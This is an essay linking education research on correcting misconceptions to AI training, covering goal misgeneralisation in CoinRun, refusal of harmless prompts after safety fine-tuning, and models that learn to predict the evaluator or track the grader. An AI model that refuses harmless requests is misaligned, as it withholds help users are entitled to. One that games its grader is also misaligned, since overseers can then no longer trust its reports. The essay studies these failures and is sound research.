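# Correcting an AI system's concepts as well as its rewards: what research on conceptual change suggests and what model experiments show

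## Why a correct reward can leave a wrong concept

Conceptual change means reorganising a learner's existing concepts rather than adding new facts. Psychologists and education researchers have studied it for more than forty years, mostly in students who come to class with a misconception, which is a mistaken concept or belief that leads to wrong answers on many related questions. A student who thinks that every moving object needs a force to keep it moving will give wrong answers about thrown balls, sliding pucks and orbiting satellites. If a teacher corrects only the answer about the ball, the student may still get the other two wrong.

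Developers of AI systems face a similar problem. They guide a system's behavior largely by scoring its outputs, and a system can score almost perfectly while sorting cases by the wrong concept. It then behaves well in training but badly elsewhere. A "concept" here is whatever a person or a model uses to group cases and draw inferences about them.

### How training shapes a model

A learned model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program sets the weights by running the model on an example, measuring how far the output falls short, and shifting the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the shortfall. It repeats this many millions of times. In a language model, the kind behind chatbots, the input is text (the prompt) and the output is a probability for each possible next word or piece of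 a word. In between, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Any concepts the model has must lie in how the weights turn text into activations and activations into output.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, list the stages in which developers typically train the leading systems. First, in pretraining, the model learns to predict text across an enormous body of writing. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply prompts with good answers, and training makes those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and a score called the reward determines which of them training makes more likely. The reward may come from human preferences between answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum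 is right.

None of these stages writes a concept into the model directly. Training adjusts the weights only through the model's outputs, so it can't directly favor one internal way of sorting inputs over another if both give the same outputs on every training example. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, note that when about 5% of the fine-tuning examples pair a harmful prompt with a refusal, the model often responds safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. So small a sample can hardly teach the model what harm is. More plausibly, it links refusal to a distinction the model could already make, and which new prompts the model refuses then depends heavily on which distinction that is.

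### A false fact, a mistaken concept, a wrong value

Lu and colleagues use the example of a harmless question about how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. If a chatbot refuses to answer, the model may encode a false fact, such as that stopping a program this way wipes the disk. It may have a mistaken concept and classify any request containing "kill" as a request for help with murder. Or it may have a wrong value and refuse even though it correctly classifies the request as harmless, because training has made it value refusal more than help.

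A single refusal could come from a false fact, a mistaken concept or a wrong value, and the wider pattern of answers is better at separating them. A false fact affects only the answers that depend on it. A mistaken concept also distorts answers about shooting a photo or blowing up a balloon, and it can let through a harmful request phrased in mild words. A model with a wrong value could tell you that a request is harmless and still refuse it. A true statement may correct the fact and a different reward may correct the value, but it is not obvious that either would correct the concept. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, conclude more generally that people and AI systems need to share the concepts they use to understand the world before anyone can attempt to align their values.

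These errors are not sharply distinct. The concept of harm includes values, so two people who disagree about whether a request is harmful may be disagreeing about the concept or about the values.

### Equal reward, no evidence

Write H for the concept "harmful request" and A for "request with alarming words". Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after a training record D:

$$\frac{P(H \mid D)}{P(A \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid H)}{P(D \mid A)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(A)}$$

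The first factor on the right, the likelihood ratio, measures how much better one concept accounts for the record than the other. If both concepts earn the same reward on every training case, the ratio is 1 and the odds afterwards equal the odds beforehand. Adding more cases of the same kind does not change the odds, so the learner's prior, the last factor, determines which concept is more probable.

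Bayes' rule describes what the evidence can support, but a neural network does not compute it as it trains. "Prior" here means everything else that makes training favour one solution: the design of the network, the training algorithm, and whatever earlier training left in the weights. Machine-learning researchers usually call this inductive bias.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 requests, each with the correct verdict, and H and A agree on 980 of them. A model that refuses by alarming words scores 98%. An ideal reasoner choosing between only these two concepts would pick H because of the 20 disagreements. Allowing for 1% of verdicts being mistaken, each disagreement favours H by 99 to 1, and the 20 together favour it by roughly 10<sup>40</sup> to 1. But training may stop when the score is good enough, and 98% may be good enough. The model could also learn a third concept, "alarming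 words, except in these 20 cases", which scores 1,000 out of 1,000. That concept fits the verdicts as well as H does, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1.

Suppose the developer then adds 200 contrasting cases, all of which A gets wrong: harmless requests with alarming words and harmful requests without them. The wrong concept still gets 980 cases right, but out of 1,200, or 81.7%. Replacing it with the right concept would now gain 18.3 points instead of 2, and a list of exceptions would need 220 entries. The developer has changed only the selection of cases, and the reward was correct both before and after the change.

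Language models trained to refuse harmful prompts can also learn to refuse harmless ones that sound similar. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers, plus 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. The two larger models responded safely to more than 90% of harmful test prompts, but the fine-tuned models also refused over 20% of prompts that only sounded harmful. To find out why, they measured how strongly a training step on one prompt changes the output on another. By this measure, harmful prompts and harmless ones with alarming words were closely linked and stayed so throughout fine-tuning, so training a model to refuse the harmful prompts also taught it to refuse the harmless ones. My loose Bayesian interpretation is that the prior leaned towards the wrong concept before safety training began.

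They also tried the remedy in the worked example, adding harmless prompts that contain alarming words, paired with helpful answers, to the fine-tuning data. The gains were uneven. On a test set called OR-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B went from answering 34% of the harmless prompts to 53%, while Llama-3-8B stayed at 59%. Even on XSTest, the test set that supplied the added prompts, the two models improved only from 66% to 74% and from 79% to 84%. The small gains may be partly because XSTest has just 250 such prompts, little more than 1% of the fine-tuning data.

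Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, traced some refusals of harmless requests to the wording of the refusals used in training. They kept the training requests fixed and changed only the answers. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 39% of the harmless XSTest prompts after training on answers that open with a stock apology and then give a reason. It complied with 71% when they cut the apology and kept the reason. Compliance with harmful prompts stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. The result partly resembles developers' trials that change how a model generalises while keeping the examples or rewards fixed.

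### CoinRun

The classic demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents (models that choose actions) to play a simple platform video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else earns anything. This reward specifies exactly what the designers wanted.

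The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, and in every one the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. It learned to get there reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well and ran to the right-hand end, but it mostly ignored the coin.

They call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from two more familiar failures. If the agent's skills had failed to carry over, it would have died or got stuck. An agent exploiting a badly specified reward would have scored highly while doing something unwanted, but this one scored poorly on the same reward it was trained on.

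The agent has one component that picks actions and another, the critic, that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. So a single correct reward had left two different wrong targets in the same network, "keep going right" in the component that picks actions and "be at the wall" in the critic.

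Test scores alone can hide a wrong concept. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and found that their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with random coin positions. A script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, by bumping into it on the way, so the agent's score is weak evidence that it had even half-learned the concept of the coin.

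Langosco and colleagues describe this as a wrong goal, but one could equally say that the agent has a wrong concept of what earns reward, one that picks out ends of levels instead of coins. The behaviour fits both descriptions, and the likelihood argument applies to both.

The reward did not distinguish the coin from the wall, so the agent's prior must have decided between them, and priors are hard to know in advance. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched the original target in colour but not shape, 89% of the time. Brown and Young used different mazes and objects, and found that shape usually guided their agents more strongly than colour. They trained 108 agents on either one target object or two in succession, and tested them on 276 pairs of objects.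 Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second target lacked. When the two targets shared a feature, the second target's new feature influenced the agent much less than it otherwise would have, and reversing the order of the stages could change the outcome significantly. These are toy agents, but a language model also starts its reward-based training after a long history of earlier training, and the result is a reason to expect that history to matter.

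### Reading a person's values through the wrong concepts

In the cases so far, the person has the right concept and the machine has the wrong one. Problems also arise when a machine has an accurate model of its surroundings but doesn't account for how a person understands them. This matters most in inverse reinforcement learning, where a system observes someone's behavior and infers the rewards that would explain it.

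Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give the example of a pedestrian who stands in a bike lane without knowing what a bike lane is. An observer who assumes that the pedestrian knows will infer that the pedestrian wants to be hit by a bicycle. In another example, Alice wants coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that can be reached only through buildings, and Alice does not realise that they are unlocked. She goes to the fast-food restaurant, and the observer concludes that she likes it better.

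The standard method infers a reward function R from an observed path ζ:

$$P(R \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R)\,P(R)$$

It computes the likelihood as if the person planned with the true map of the situation, T. The remedy is to treat the person's own simplified map, T̃, as a second unknown and infer the two together:

$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T})\,P(R, \tilde{T})$$

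Alice's trip to the fast-food restaurant now has two explanations: she likes fast food, or she didn't know the doors were unlocked. Her other trips can help tell them apart.

Rane and colleagues also bound the loss in performance from leaving T̃ out. The gap between the two methods is at most the mismatch between the maps, times the largest reward, times γ/(1−γ)², where γ is the weight on the future relative to the present. That last factor is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. The actual gap may be smaller, but the bound shows how the effect of a small misunderstanding about the map can grow over a long plan.

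In the hardest of the simulated maze scenarios, the walker preferred a pink goal but did not know about the shortcuts, and so reached pink in only one maze out of three. The standard method confidently inferred that the walker preferred yellow, while joint inference correctly identified pink. Of the 100 people who watched the same paths, 70% also identified pink, compared with 98% or 99% who answered correctly in the easier scenarios. People's judgements about rewards correlated with the joint method's at 0.97 and with the standard method's at 0.76, but these correlations are weak evidence because there were only four scenarios.

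A more serious limit of the experiment, which the researchers acknowledge, is that they told the program beforehand which feature a walker might be missing. A real street has countless features that somebody might overlook. Joint inference can choose among candidate concepts, but the candidates have to come from elsewhere.

### Would more varied cases be enough?

A sceptic can reply that this doesn't call for a special theory of concepts, because CoinRun's training levels were too uniform and reward on a wider range of cases would have corrected the concept along with the behaviour. There is good evidence for this. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) scattered the coin over the rightmost fifth of the level during training, and the agent could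 then handle coins placed anywhere.

Theory also lends some support. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent must have learned an approximately correct model of what causes what if it performs close to optimally under a large enough set of changes to its environment. If its performance is optimal, the model must be exactly correct. The conditions are demanding, because the changes must cover all mixtures of local interventions on the environment's variables and the agent's decision must not affect the environment, which rules out games like CoinRun. The proof also assumes an agent that already copes with all these changes, and does not show that any practical training will produce one.

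Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that training can produce an agent with the wrong goal if too few training cases separate the wrong goal from the right one. Suppose the total reward in each case ranges from 0 to 1, and a share α of cases separate the two goals. An agent that pursues the wrong goal loses nothing on the other cases and at most 1 on each separating case, so its average loss is at most α. If training can end at any result within ε of the best, it can produce this agent whenever α is no larger than ε.

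In two of their three maze games, ordinary training went wrong until about 10% of levels were separating cases; in the third, about 1% was enough. The worked example began at 2%, inside that range, and ended at 18.3%, above it, though thresholds from small mazes may not carry over to language models. The researchers also tested methods that find the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score and train on those more often. In the game where the cheese was usually in the corner of the maze, these methods succeeded with 1% separating cases, while ordinary training failed. When there were no separating cases at all, the methods had none to train on more often, unless they could create them by editing other levels.

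Variety works when training includes enough cases where the rival concepts differ, and those cases are rewarded correctly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the rewards are correct, which requires a lot from the overseer. The overseer does not have to list every wrong concept if a search can find the cases that matter, but does have to know the right answer in those cases. For example, Armstrong and colleagues' program examined new CoinRun levels without any reward information and produced two candidate goals, the coin and the right-hand end. A person who already knew that the coin was the goal chose it from two images, one for each candidate. With that one bit of information, the retrained agent's success rate rose to 71.70%.

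In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe a model that learns from a human engineer's verdicts to judge whether computer code is correct. If the engineer never errs on the training examples, "correct code" and "code that the engineer would pass" earn identical rewards. The two concepts lead to different judgments only later, on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to spot. The researchers prove that if a training method is indifferent between agents that perform equally well in training, it may produce one that predicts the evaluator instead of one that reports what it believes, even when all the feedback is correct. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and they follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable agent will predict the evaluator. Under the first result, an honest agent isn't guaranteed, but training could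 still produce one by luck or through a prior that favours honest answers. That result also assumes that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so the difficulty remains even when they do.

Training on more varied tasks does little to rule out the concept "whatever the grader will score highly". *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a study of successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model, starts from the hypothesis that tracking the grader is a reliable route to high reward under almost any reward function. A broader mix of tasks can reduce the reward a model gets for relying on "go right" or "alarming words", but a model that tracks the grader loses no reward on any of them, because the same grader scores them all. This concept and the intended one lead to different behaviour only when the grader is wrong, and in those cases the model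 gets more reward for following the grader.

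## Theories of how people revise their concepts

Students, too, can earn good marks with the wrong concept. In *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception* (1982), Posner, Strike and colleagues noted that physics students can apply the formulas of relativity without revising the ideas about space and time that those formulas contradict. They distinguished assimilation, in which learners fit new material into the concepts they already have, from accommodation, in which learners replace or reorganise their central concepts. Only accommodation is conceptual change in the strict sense.

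### Four conditions for giving up a concept

Posner and colleagues borrowed from philosophers of science, who had studied why scientists abandon one theory for another. They proposed that people rarely make a major change to their concepts unless four conditions hold:

1. They are dissatisfied with the old conception, typically because it has left them with a store of unsolved puzzles.
2. The new conception is intelligible, meaning that they can form a coherent picture of what it says about the world.
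3. It is plausible. It seems able to solve the old puzzles, and it fits with other things they believe.
4. It is fruitful, in that it promises to explain new things or open up new lines of inquiry.

Their example was the belief that time passes at the same rate everywhere. Einstein's special theory of relativity contradicts this belief, because in it a clock moving past you runs slow by your measurements. The effect is far too small to notice at everyday speeds.

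A teacher can create dissatisfaction with Newtonian physics by pointing to mesons, unstable particles that last much longer at high speed than that theory predicts. Making the new conception intelligible is harder than it seems. Relativity rests on two postulates: the laws of nature are the same for all observers in steady relative motion, and light in a vacuum has the same speed for all of them. Students can grasp each one separately, but they have to imagine a world in which both are true, including what that implies about time. Even then, the theory will seem implausible to someone who is sure that time passes at only one rate. The teacher can show that the theory is fruitful by explaining how physicists use it, for example to design particle accelerators and calculate how long stars last.

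The researchers interviewed students who had finished a unit on relativity in an introductory college course, as well as several instructors. One student, CP, read a derivation showing that two clocks would disagree and still maintained that time "just seems to go on at a certain rate everywhere". She compared the clock readings to potential energy, where the choice of zero is arbitrary. SL, a tutor on the course, accepted the formula for the shortening of moving rods but treated the shortening as a distortion of perception. Both had assimilated relativity to the idea it was supposed to replace. Another student, HU, did accept that lengths and times change, citing the meson data. But his readiness to accept strange results kept him from noticing that one of his predictions was wrong.

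HU was unusual. Although the course included videotapes of two experiments, students showed little sign in interviews of having noticed any conflict with their old ideas. Posner and colleagues argue that contrary evidence causes dissatisfaction only if learners understand why it conflicts with their conception, think they need to reconcile the two, care about consistency, and have tried and failed to fit the evidence into that conception. Otherwise, it is easier for them to doubt the observation, call it irrelevant, or decide that science has nothing to do with the real world.

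These interviews illustrate the four conditions but do not test them, since the researchers did not compare learners who met the conditions with learners who did not. The first condition, dissatisfaction, can apparently come from a taste for simplicity as well as from failed predictions. Posner and colleagues acknowledge that Copernicus offered his theory as a simpler and more harmonious picture, not as a response to anomalies, and that much of the evidence for relativity came years after Einstein proposed it. In *A History of Conceptual Change Research*, diSessa (2014) writes that Posner and colleagues did not mean the conditions as a psychological model or a lesson plan, although many educators built lessons around them. In 1990, Strike and Posner revised the account to include motivation and other influences that are not purely rational.

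### Why different errors may need different remedies

Many errors are much easier to correct than a belief about the nature of time. Chi, in *Three Types of Conceptual Change* (2008), argues that the remedy depends on the level at which a learner's knowledge conflicts with the correct account. The lowest level is a single false belief, such as that the heart adds oxygen to the blood. The learner knows that some organ does this but has the wrong one in mind, so a sentence about the lungs may be enough. In a study Chi describes, 12 eighth-grade students revised 71% of their 31 stable false beliefs about circulation after reading a text that contradicted those beliefs.

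A flawed mental model is a set of beliefs that fit together and produce consistent wrong answers. Blood makes a separate trip to the lungs to collect oxygen, but about half of the students in Chi's studies thought that it travels in a single loop, from the heart to the body and back, and picks up oxygen in the heart. A student with this single-loop model can read that the right side of the heart pumps blood to the lungs, believe it, and still keep the model by assuming that the lungs, like other organs, receive oxygen from the blood.

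In a later chapter, *Two Kinds and Four Sub-Types of Misconceived Knowledge, Ways to Change It* (2013), Chi reports that 22 students with the single-loop model held from 5 to 35 correct beliefs about circulation, so the number of facts a student knew was a poor guide to whether the student had the right model. Chi suggests contradicting many of the false beliefs, targeting the assumptions that hold the model together, or asking students to compare a diagram of their own model with the correct one. Five of eight students switched to the correct model after reading a passage and explaining it to themselves, which is encouraging, though the sample is very small.

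The highest-level error is a category mistake, which puts a concept in the wrong basic category. Many people treat heat as a substance. They speak of closing a door to stop the heat getting out, and think ice cools a drink because coldness flows from the ice into the drink. Chi instead classes heat as a process. Faster molecules in the drink collide with slower ones in the ice and transfer some of their speed to them, so no hot or cold substance has to travel.

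A student who is told that the ice in a drink contains no coldness could accept this and conclude that a substance called warmth must leak out of the drink instead. The correction changes which substance the student thinks is moving, and in which direction, but not the belief that a substance is moving. Chi draws this distinction by testing which statements make sense. "The glass is green" makes sense even if the glass is clear, but "the baseball game is green" does not, because games have no colour. A refutation can replace a wrong colour or a wrong organ with the right one, but it does not help when the concept should have no colour or container at all.

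Chi therefore proposes telling learners directly that the concept belongs to another category. This works well if they already have that category. A child who thinks a whale is a fish, for example, usually knows what a mammal is. Heat transfer is harder because most students realise that it is a process but expect a process to have an identifiable cause and a sequence of steps. Chi calls heat transfer an emergent process, in which a pattern arises from many simultaneous interactions and no single participant causes it, as when a crowd jams a doorway. Students who lack this category can't move heat into it. In the 2013 chapter, Chi added the missing category as a fourth type of error, which teachers have to remedy by teaching the category first.

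Chi uses a study by Law and Ogborne to show how hard such errors can be to correct. Students wrote their ideas about motion as rules in a computer program, and one student expected the program to name gravity as the cause of an apple's fall. When it did not, she rewrote the rule, and when that failed, she rewrote it again. She was willing to change her mind, but every version assumed that some source must supply a force for every motion. Her repairs resemble those of a model that learns "refuse alarming words, except in these 20 cases".

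Chi's explanation risks being circular because she proposes category mistakes as an operational definition of robust misconceptions. If researchers identify a category mistake by its resistance to correction, they cannot also use it to explain that resistance. They need independent evidence of the mistake, and everyday language is not very good evidence. People talk about letting heat out, but they also talk about letting out their anger, and Chi uses anger to show how easily people borrow words from another category without confusing the two.

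### A coherent framework or loosely connected pieces?

To choose among these remedies, a teacher has to know what the student's concept is, but researchers disagree about whether there is usually one concept to find. Physicists say, for example, that only gravity acts on a ball thrown straight up after it leaves the hand, if air resistance is ignored. Many students describe two forces. They say the hand gives the ball an upward force, which fades until it balances gravity at the top, and then gravity takes over.

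The psychologist Michael McCloskey took answers like this as evidence that students have a coherent theory of motion, similar to the medieval theory of impetus. Stella Vosniadou defends a more moderate view in *The Development of Students' Understanding of Science* (2019). She holds that young children form a "framework theory" before they have any science lessons, a loose but fairly coherent set of assumptions about, for example, which things can move by themselves. When a lesson conflicts with the framework, children combine the two, so the resulting misconceptions are partly a product of teaching. Children may say that night falls because the sun goes behind the mountains and also because the earth moves. Other combinations are more consistent. In earlier research by Vosniadou and Brewer, children who heard that the earth is round pictured it as round and flat, like a pancake.

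Andrea diSessa thinks untrained people's ideas about physics consist of hundreds or thousands of small pieces, which he calls p-prims. One is the idea that more effort produces more effect and more resistance produces less. Different situations bring different pieces to mind. For example, the top of a tossed ball's flight suggests balance. Teachers can reuse many of these pieces. The upward force students describe is close to what physicists call momentum, and their sense of balance is a rough version of the conservation of energy.

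The two views have different implications for correction. If Vosniadou is right, a lesson that leaves the framework alone will tend to produce hybrids like the pancake earth, while changing the framework should eventually change many answers together. Students need practice in many contexts if diSessa is right, because a student who learns the correct answer for a ball may still get a puck wrong. He considers it implausible that a teacher could confront and remove hundreds of wrong ideas one at a time.

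The strongest evidence for coherence came from Ioannides and Vosniadou, who asked 105 children, from kindergarten to high school, 27 questions about force. They classified almost 90% of the children as consistently using one of a small number of meanings of force. DiSessa, Gillespie and Esterly (2004) followed the same procedure closely in *Coherence versus fragmentation in the development of the concept of force* but could not confirm the result. They also asked about new situations, and the children's answers shifted systematically with features that the original study had not considered.

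diSessa and colleagues also cite an experiment by Michael Ranney, who asked people to predict the path of a pendulum bob released in mid-swing and that of a trapeze artist letting go in mid-swing. Only 20% gave matching predictions. Even when people said that the two situations were fundamentally similar, they drew the same path only 31% of the time.

Vosniadou objects that the evidence that knowledge comes in pieces is drawn from older students and adults, whose ideas already mix intuition with half-learned science. Her objection does not explain the failed replication, because diSessa and colleagues matched the age range of the original study. Samarapungavan and Wiers, however, found that roughly 80% of their subjects consistently used a coherent explanation of evolution. Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring Sources of Variation in Studies of Knowledge Structure Coherence*, describe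 substantial variation between countries in how consistently students explain force, although they found no difference between two Turkish cities. How coherent people's ideas are may depend on the topic and on who is answering.

The positions also overlap. Vosniadou accepts that p-prims may exist within a framework, and diSessa accepts that naive ideas are partly systematic. Classroom results have not settled the disagreement, since both camps recommend discussion and analogies. diSessa observes that almost every reported teaching method based on conceptual change works and that none is unquestionably better than the others.

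### Correction as competition between old and new

Posner and colleagues describe one concept displacing another. Panayiota Kendeou and Edward O'Brien start from the opposite assumption, that new information does not erase old information. Their Knowledge Revision Components framework (KReC), published in 2014, describes what happens as someone reads a correction. *KReC-MD* (Butterfuss and Kendeou, 2021) sets out the framework's five principles. In KReC, "activation" means how available an idea is to the reader at a given moment, not the numbers inside a neural network.

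1. Encoding: an idea in long-term memory may fade or suffer interference, but a reader cannot simply delete or overwrite it.
2. Passive activation: whatever a person reads automatically brings related memories to mind, including wrong ones.
3. Coactivation: the old idea and the correction have to be active at the same time, or they never come into contact.
4. Integration: the reader links the two in a single network of ideas.
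5. Competing activation: the total amount of activation is limited, so the idea with more connections draws it away from the other.

A refutation text states a misconception, says it is false, and explains the correct view. One might begin, "Many people think the heart adds oxygen to the blood, but the lungs do this." This activates the old belief and the correct one together. The text could then explain that blood in the lungs passes very close to the air, so oxygen can cross into it. A causal explanation is especially useful because it connects the correct idea to many others at once.

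A toy calculation, which is not part of KReC, shows how the competition could work. Suppose two ideas share activation in proportion to their number of connections. An old belief with 4 connections gets 80% of the activation when the correction has only 1. If an explanation brings the correction up to 12 connections, the old belief's share falls to 25%. Against an old belief with 36 connections, the same explanation would leave the old belief with 75%. The old belief keeps some activation in both cases.

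Kendeou and O'Brien define revision as a gradual fall in the activation of the misconception, a more modest goal than reorganising a concept. Butterfuss and Kendeou also limit the account to misconceptions about individual beliefs, the lowest of Chi's levels. More connections might not help a student who thinks of heat as a substance, because they could interpret every part of the explanation in terms of substances.

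Butterfuss and Kendeou suggest how the account could extend to more general beliefs. A reader may believe that vaccines cause autism, contain toxic ingredients and often have side effects, and all three beliefs may support a general belief that vaccines are dangerous. Several texts that each correct one specific belief could together strengthen the rival idea that vaccines are safe. Butterfuss and Kendeou propose this extension for future experiments. They expect it to work better when the sources are credible, and they cite an earlier experiment in which corrections from less credible sources worked less well. Readers usually pay attention to the source only if someone tells them to or if they notice a conflict.

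### Predictions to test on models

These theories are about people, but six of their claims suggest experiments on language models. Researchers can vary the text in a model's training data or prompt and measure which answers change.

1. **Prior plausibility matters.** A model should adopt a new claim more readily if the claim fits what it has already learned. Researchers could train a model on equal amounts of text for several claims that it initially rates as more or less probable.
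2. **Many connections make a belief resistant.** A fact that bears on many others should be harder to change than an isolated one. Well-connected facts also tend to be ones that a model is confident about, so a fair test has to hold confidence constant.
3. **Naming the error beside the correction helps.** Researchers could compare two training texts of equal length that give the same explanation, only one of which states and rejects the misconception. The benefit may be small for simple errors, since Chi's students also revised false beliefs about circulation when the text merely gave the correct fact.
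4. **Intermediate cases help.** Posner and colleagues think that analogies make a new idea intelligible, and Vosniadou recommends introducing scientific ideas gradually. A bridging analogy supplies a case between one that the learner gets right and one that the learner gets wrong. Adding such cases to the training text should make the final claim easier to learn.
5. **The old conception persists.** After a successful correction, the old answer should come back under some prompts or after further training, or researchers should still be able to detect it in the model's activations. Vosniadou, like Kendeou and O'Brien, expects old ideas to survive in people.
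6. **Source credibility matters.** The same correction should have more effect when the text attributes it to a reliable source, particularly if something draws attention to the source.

Testing any of these predictions requires questions from many different contexts, because a model might, like Ranney's subjects, call two problems similar and still answer them differently. Any learner that weighs evidence sensibly should consider prior plausibility and the reliability of a source, so confirming those two predictions would be weak evidence that models revise concepts as people do. It would be stronger evidence if naming the error helped a model when the explanation was held constant.

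Several human factors have no clear counterpart in a model. A student may not care about physics, may feel threatened by a challenge to a firm belief, or may be reading only to pass a test. Training changes a model's weights whether or not anything in the model registers a contradiction, and the error it reduces is not obviously like a student's dissatisfaction. Vosniadou also considers inhibitory control important, meaning the ability to hold back an intuitive answer. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering might do something comparable. It is unclear whether a model has anything like KReC's limited supply of activation. A language model's probabilities for the next word must add up to 1, so possible answers compete at the output, but this does not show that ideas compete in the same way inside the network.

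A student's everyday experience also keeps supporting the old idea. Moving objects slow down unless something pushes them, and the sun appears to cross the sky. Developers who fine-tune a model, however, can exclude the examples that taught it the wrong concept from the new training data.

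## Experiments that confront students and language models with contrary evidence

Many science lessons try to make students dissatisfied with a misconception by showing them anomalous data, meaning evidence that contradicts it. A teacher whose class thinks heavy objects fall faster might drop two blocks of different weights to show that they land together. Chinn and Brewer (1993), in *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition*, describe one such demonstration, after which some students insisted that the blocks must weigh the same. Two others reasoned that the blocks had fallen at different speeds, but that a drop of about a metre was too short to show the difference.

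Language models also encounter contrary evidence, for example when a user objects to an answer or a program returns an unexpected result. In some experiments they give up an answer at almost any objection, while in others they keep a false belief no matter how plainly the prompt contradicts it.

### The range of responses

Chinn and Brewer collected examples of how people respond to data that contradict their theories, and sorted the responses into seven types. The examples came from classrooms, psychology experiments and the history of science. They argue that anyone who meets such data has to decide whether to believe the data, how to explain them, and whether to change the theory.

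| Response | Accepts the data? | Explains the response? | Changes the theory? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | No | No | No | A pupil reads that all food comes ultimately from plants, with milk as the example, and reports that the text is "just about milk" |
| Rejecting | No | Yes | No | Meters show the same current on both sides of a light bulb, and students who think that the bulb uses current up say the equipment is broken |
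| Excluding | Yes, or undecided | No | No | Children who think that blocks balance at the middle declare blocks with a hidden weight impossible to balance, and stop worrying about them |
| Holding in abeyance | Yes | Not yet | No | A student who doubts quantum mechanics responds to evidence for it with "I'll tell you in 20 years" |
| Reinterpreting | Yes | Yes | No | A six-year-old expects one pan of a balance to sink, sees that the pans stay level, and says this is because both weights are light |
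| Peripheral change | Yes | Yes | Partly | An opponent of Galileo sees mountains on the moon, which he believes is a perfect sphere, and decides that they lie inside a sphere of transparent crystal |
| Theory change | Yes | Yes | Yes | After more than a decade of experiments, leading chemists abandon the phlogiston theory of burning for Lavoisier's oxygen theory |

*An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science* (Chinn and Brewer, 1998) tested the list of seven responses and mostly supported it. The paper added an eighth response, professing uncertainty about whether the data are valid, which would cover a student who can't say whether the meters are working.

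Many scientists who respond in these ways have good reason to. Chinn and Brewer quote the physicist Richard Muller's estimate that a scientist who dismisses every claim of a great discovery will be right 95% of the time. They want teachers to avoid "blind theory change", such as a student giving up the laws of thermodynamics over a newspaper report of a perpetual motion machine.

### How often people change their theory

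*Psychological Responses to Anomalous Data* (Chinn and Brewer, 1992) describes an experiment with 54 undergraduates that gives the clearest counts of how students respond to contrary evidence. The students read about the theory that a meteor caused the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs. Half read five pages of evidence for it, including a crater of the right size and age. The rest read about only one piece of evidence, a layer of clay unusually rich in iridium, a metal that meteors contain. All the students then read two findings against the theory and a description of a rival theory that volcanoes caused the extinction. One finding, from a small laboratory model, implied that a meteor would have blocked all sunlight for 18 months and killed everything on earth, which did not happen.

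| Response to a contrary finding | After five pages of support | After one piece of support |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | 0 | 0 |
| Rejecting | 27 (57%) | 25 (54%) |
| Excluding | 0 | 0 |
| Holding in abeyance | 3 (6%) | 1 (2%) |
| Reinterpreting | 6 (13%) | 2 (4%) |
| Theory change | 11 (23%) | 18 (39%) |

The count has no separate row for peripheral changes. The fact that no students ignored the findings means little, because they had to rate each finding and explain the rating. With so few responses, the difference in theory change between the groups could be due to chance. The groups differed more clearly in their final ratings of the two theories, on a scale from 0 to 10. Students who had read the long text gave the meteor theory 7.2 and the volcano theory 4.3, while the others gave them 4.5 and 6.1.

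Each group sensibly preferred the theory that explained more of the evidence it had seen, so this is not necessarily stubbornness. By Chinn and Brewer's count, the meteor theory explained 9 of the 11 pieces of evidence that the first group had seen by the end, and the volcano theory explained 3. For the second group, the meteor theory explained one of the three pieces, and the volcano theory explained all three.

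Students' resistance to contrary evidence is harder to justify in a second experiment. In Chinn and Brewer's *Factors that Influence How People Respond to Anomalous Data* (1993), 64 undergraduates read seven pieces of evidence for the meteor theory of dinosaur extinction and then one finding against it. Some read that the clay layer had taken 10,000 years to form, whereas the theory implies a few months or years. Chinn and Brewer counted students as accepting the finding only if they rated it both valid and inconsistent with the meteor theory. Of the 32 students who strongly believed the theory, 4 accepted the finding, compared with 6 of the 10 who had already come to prefer the volcano theory.

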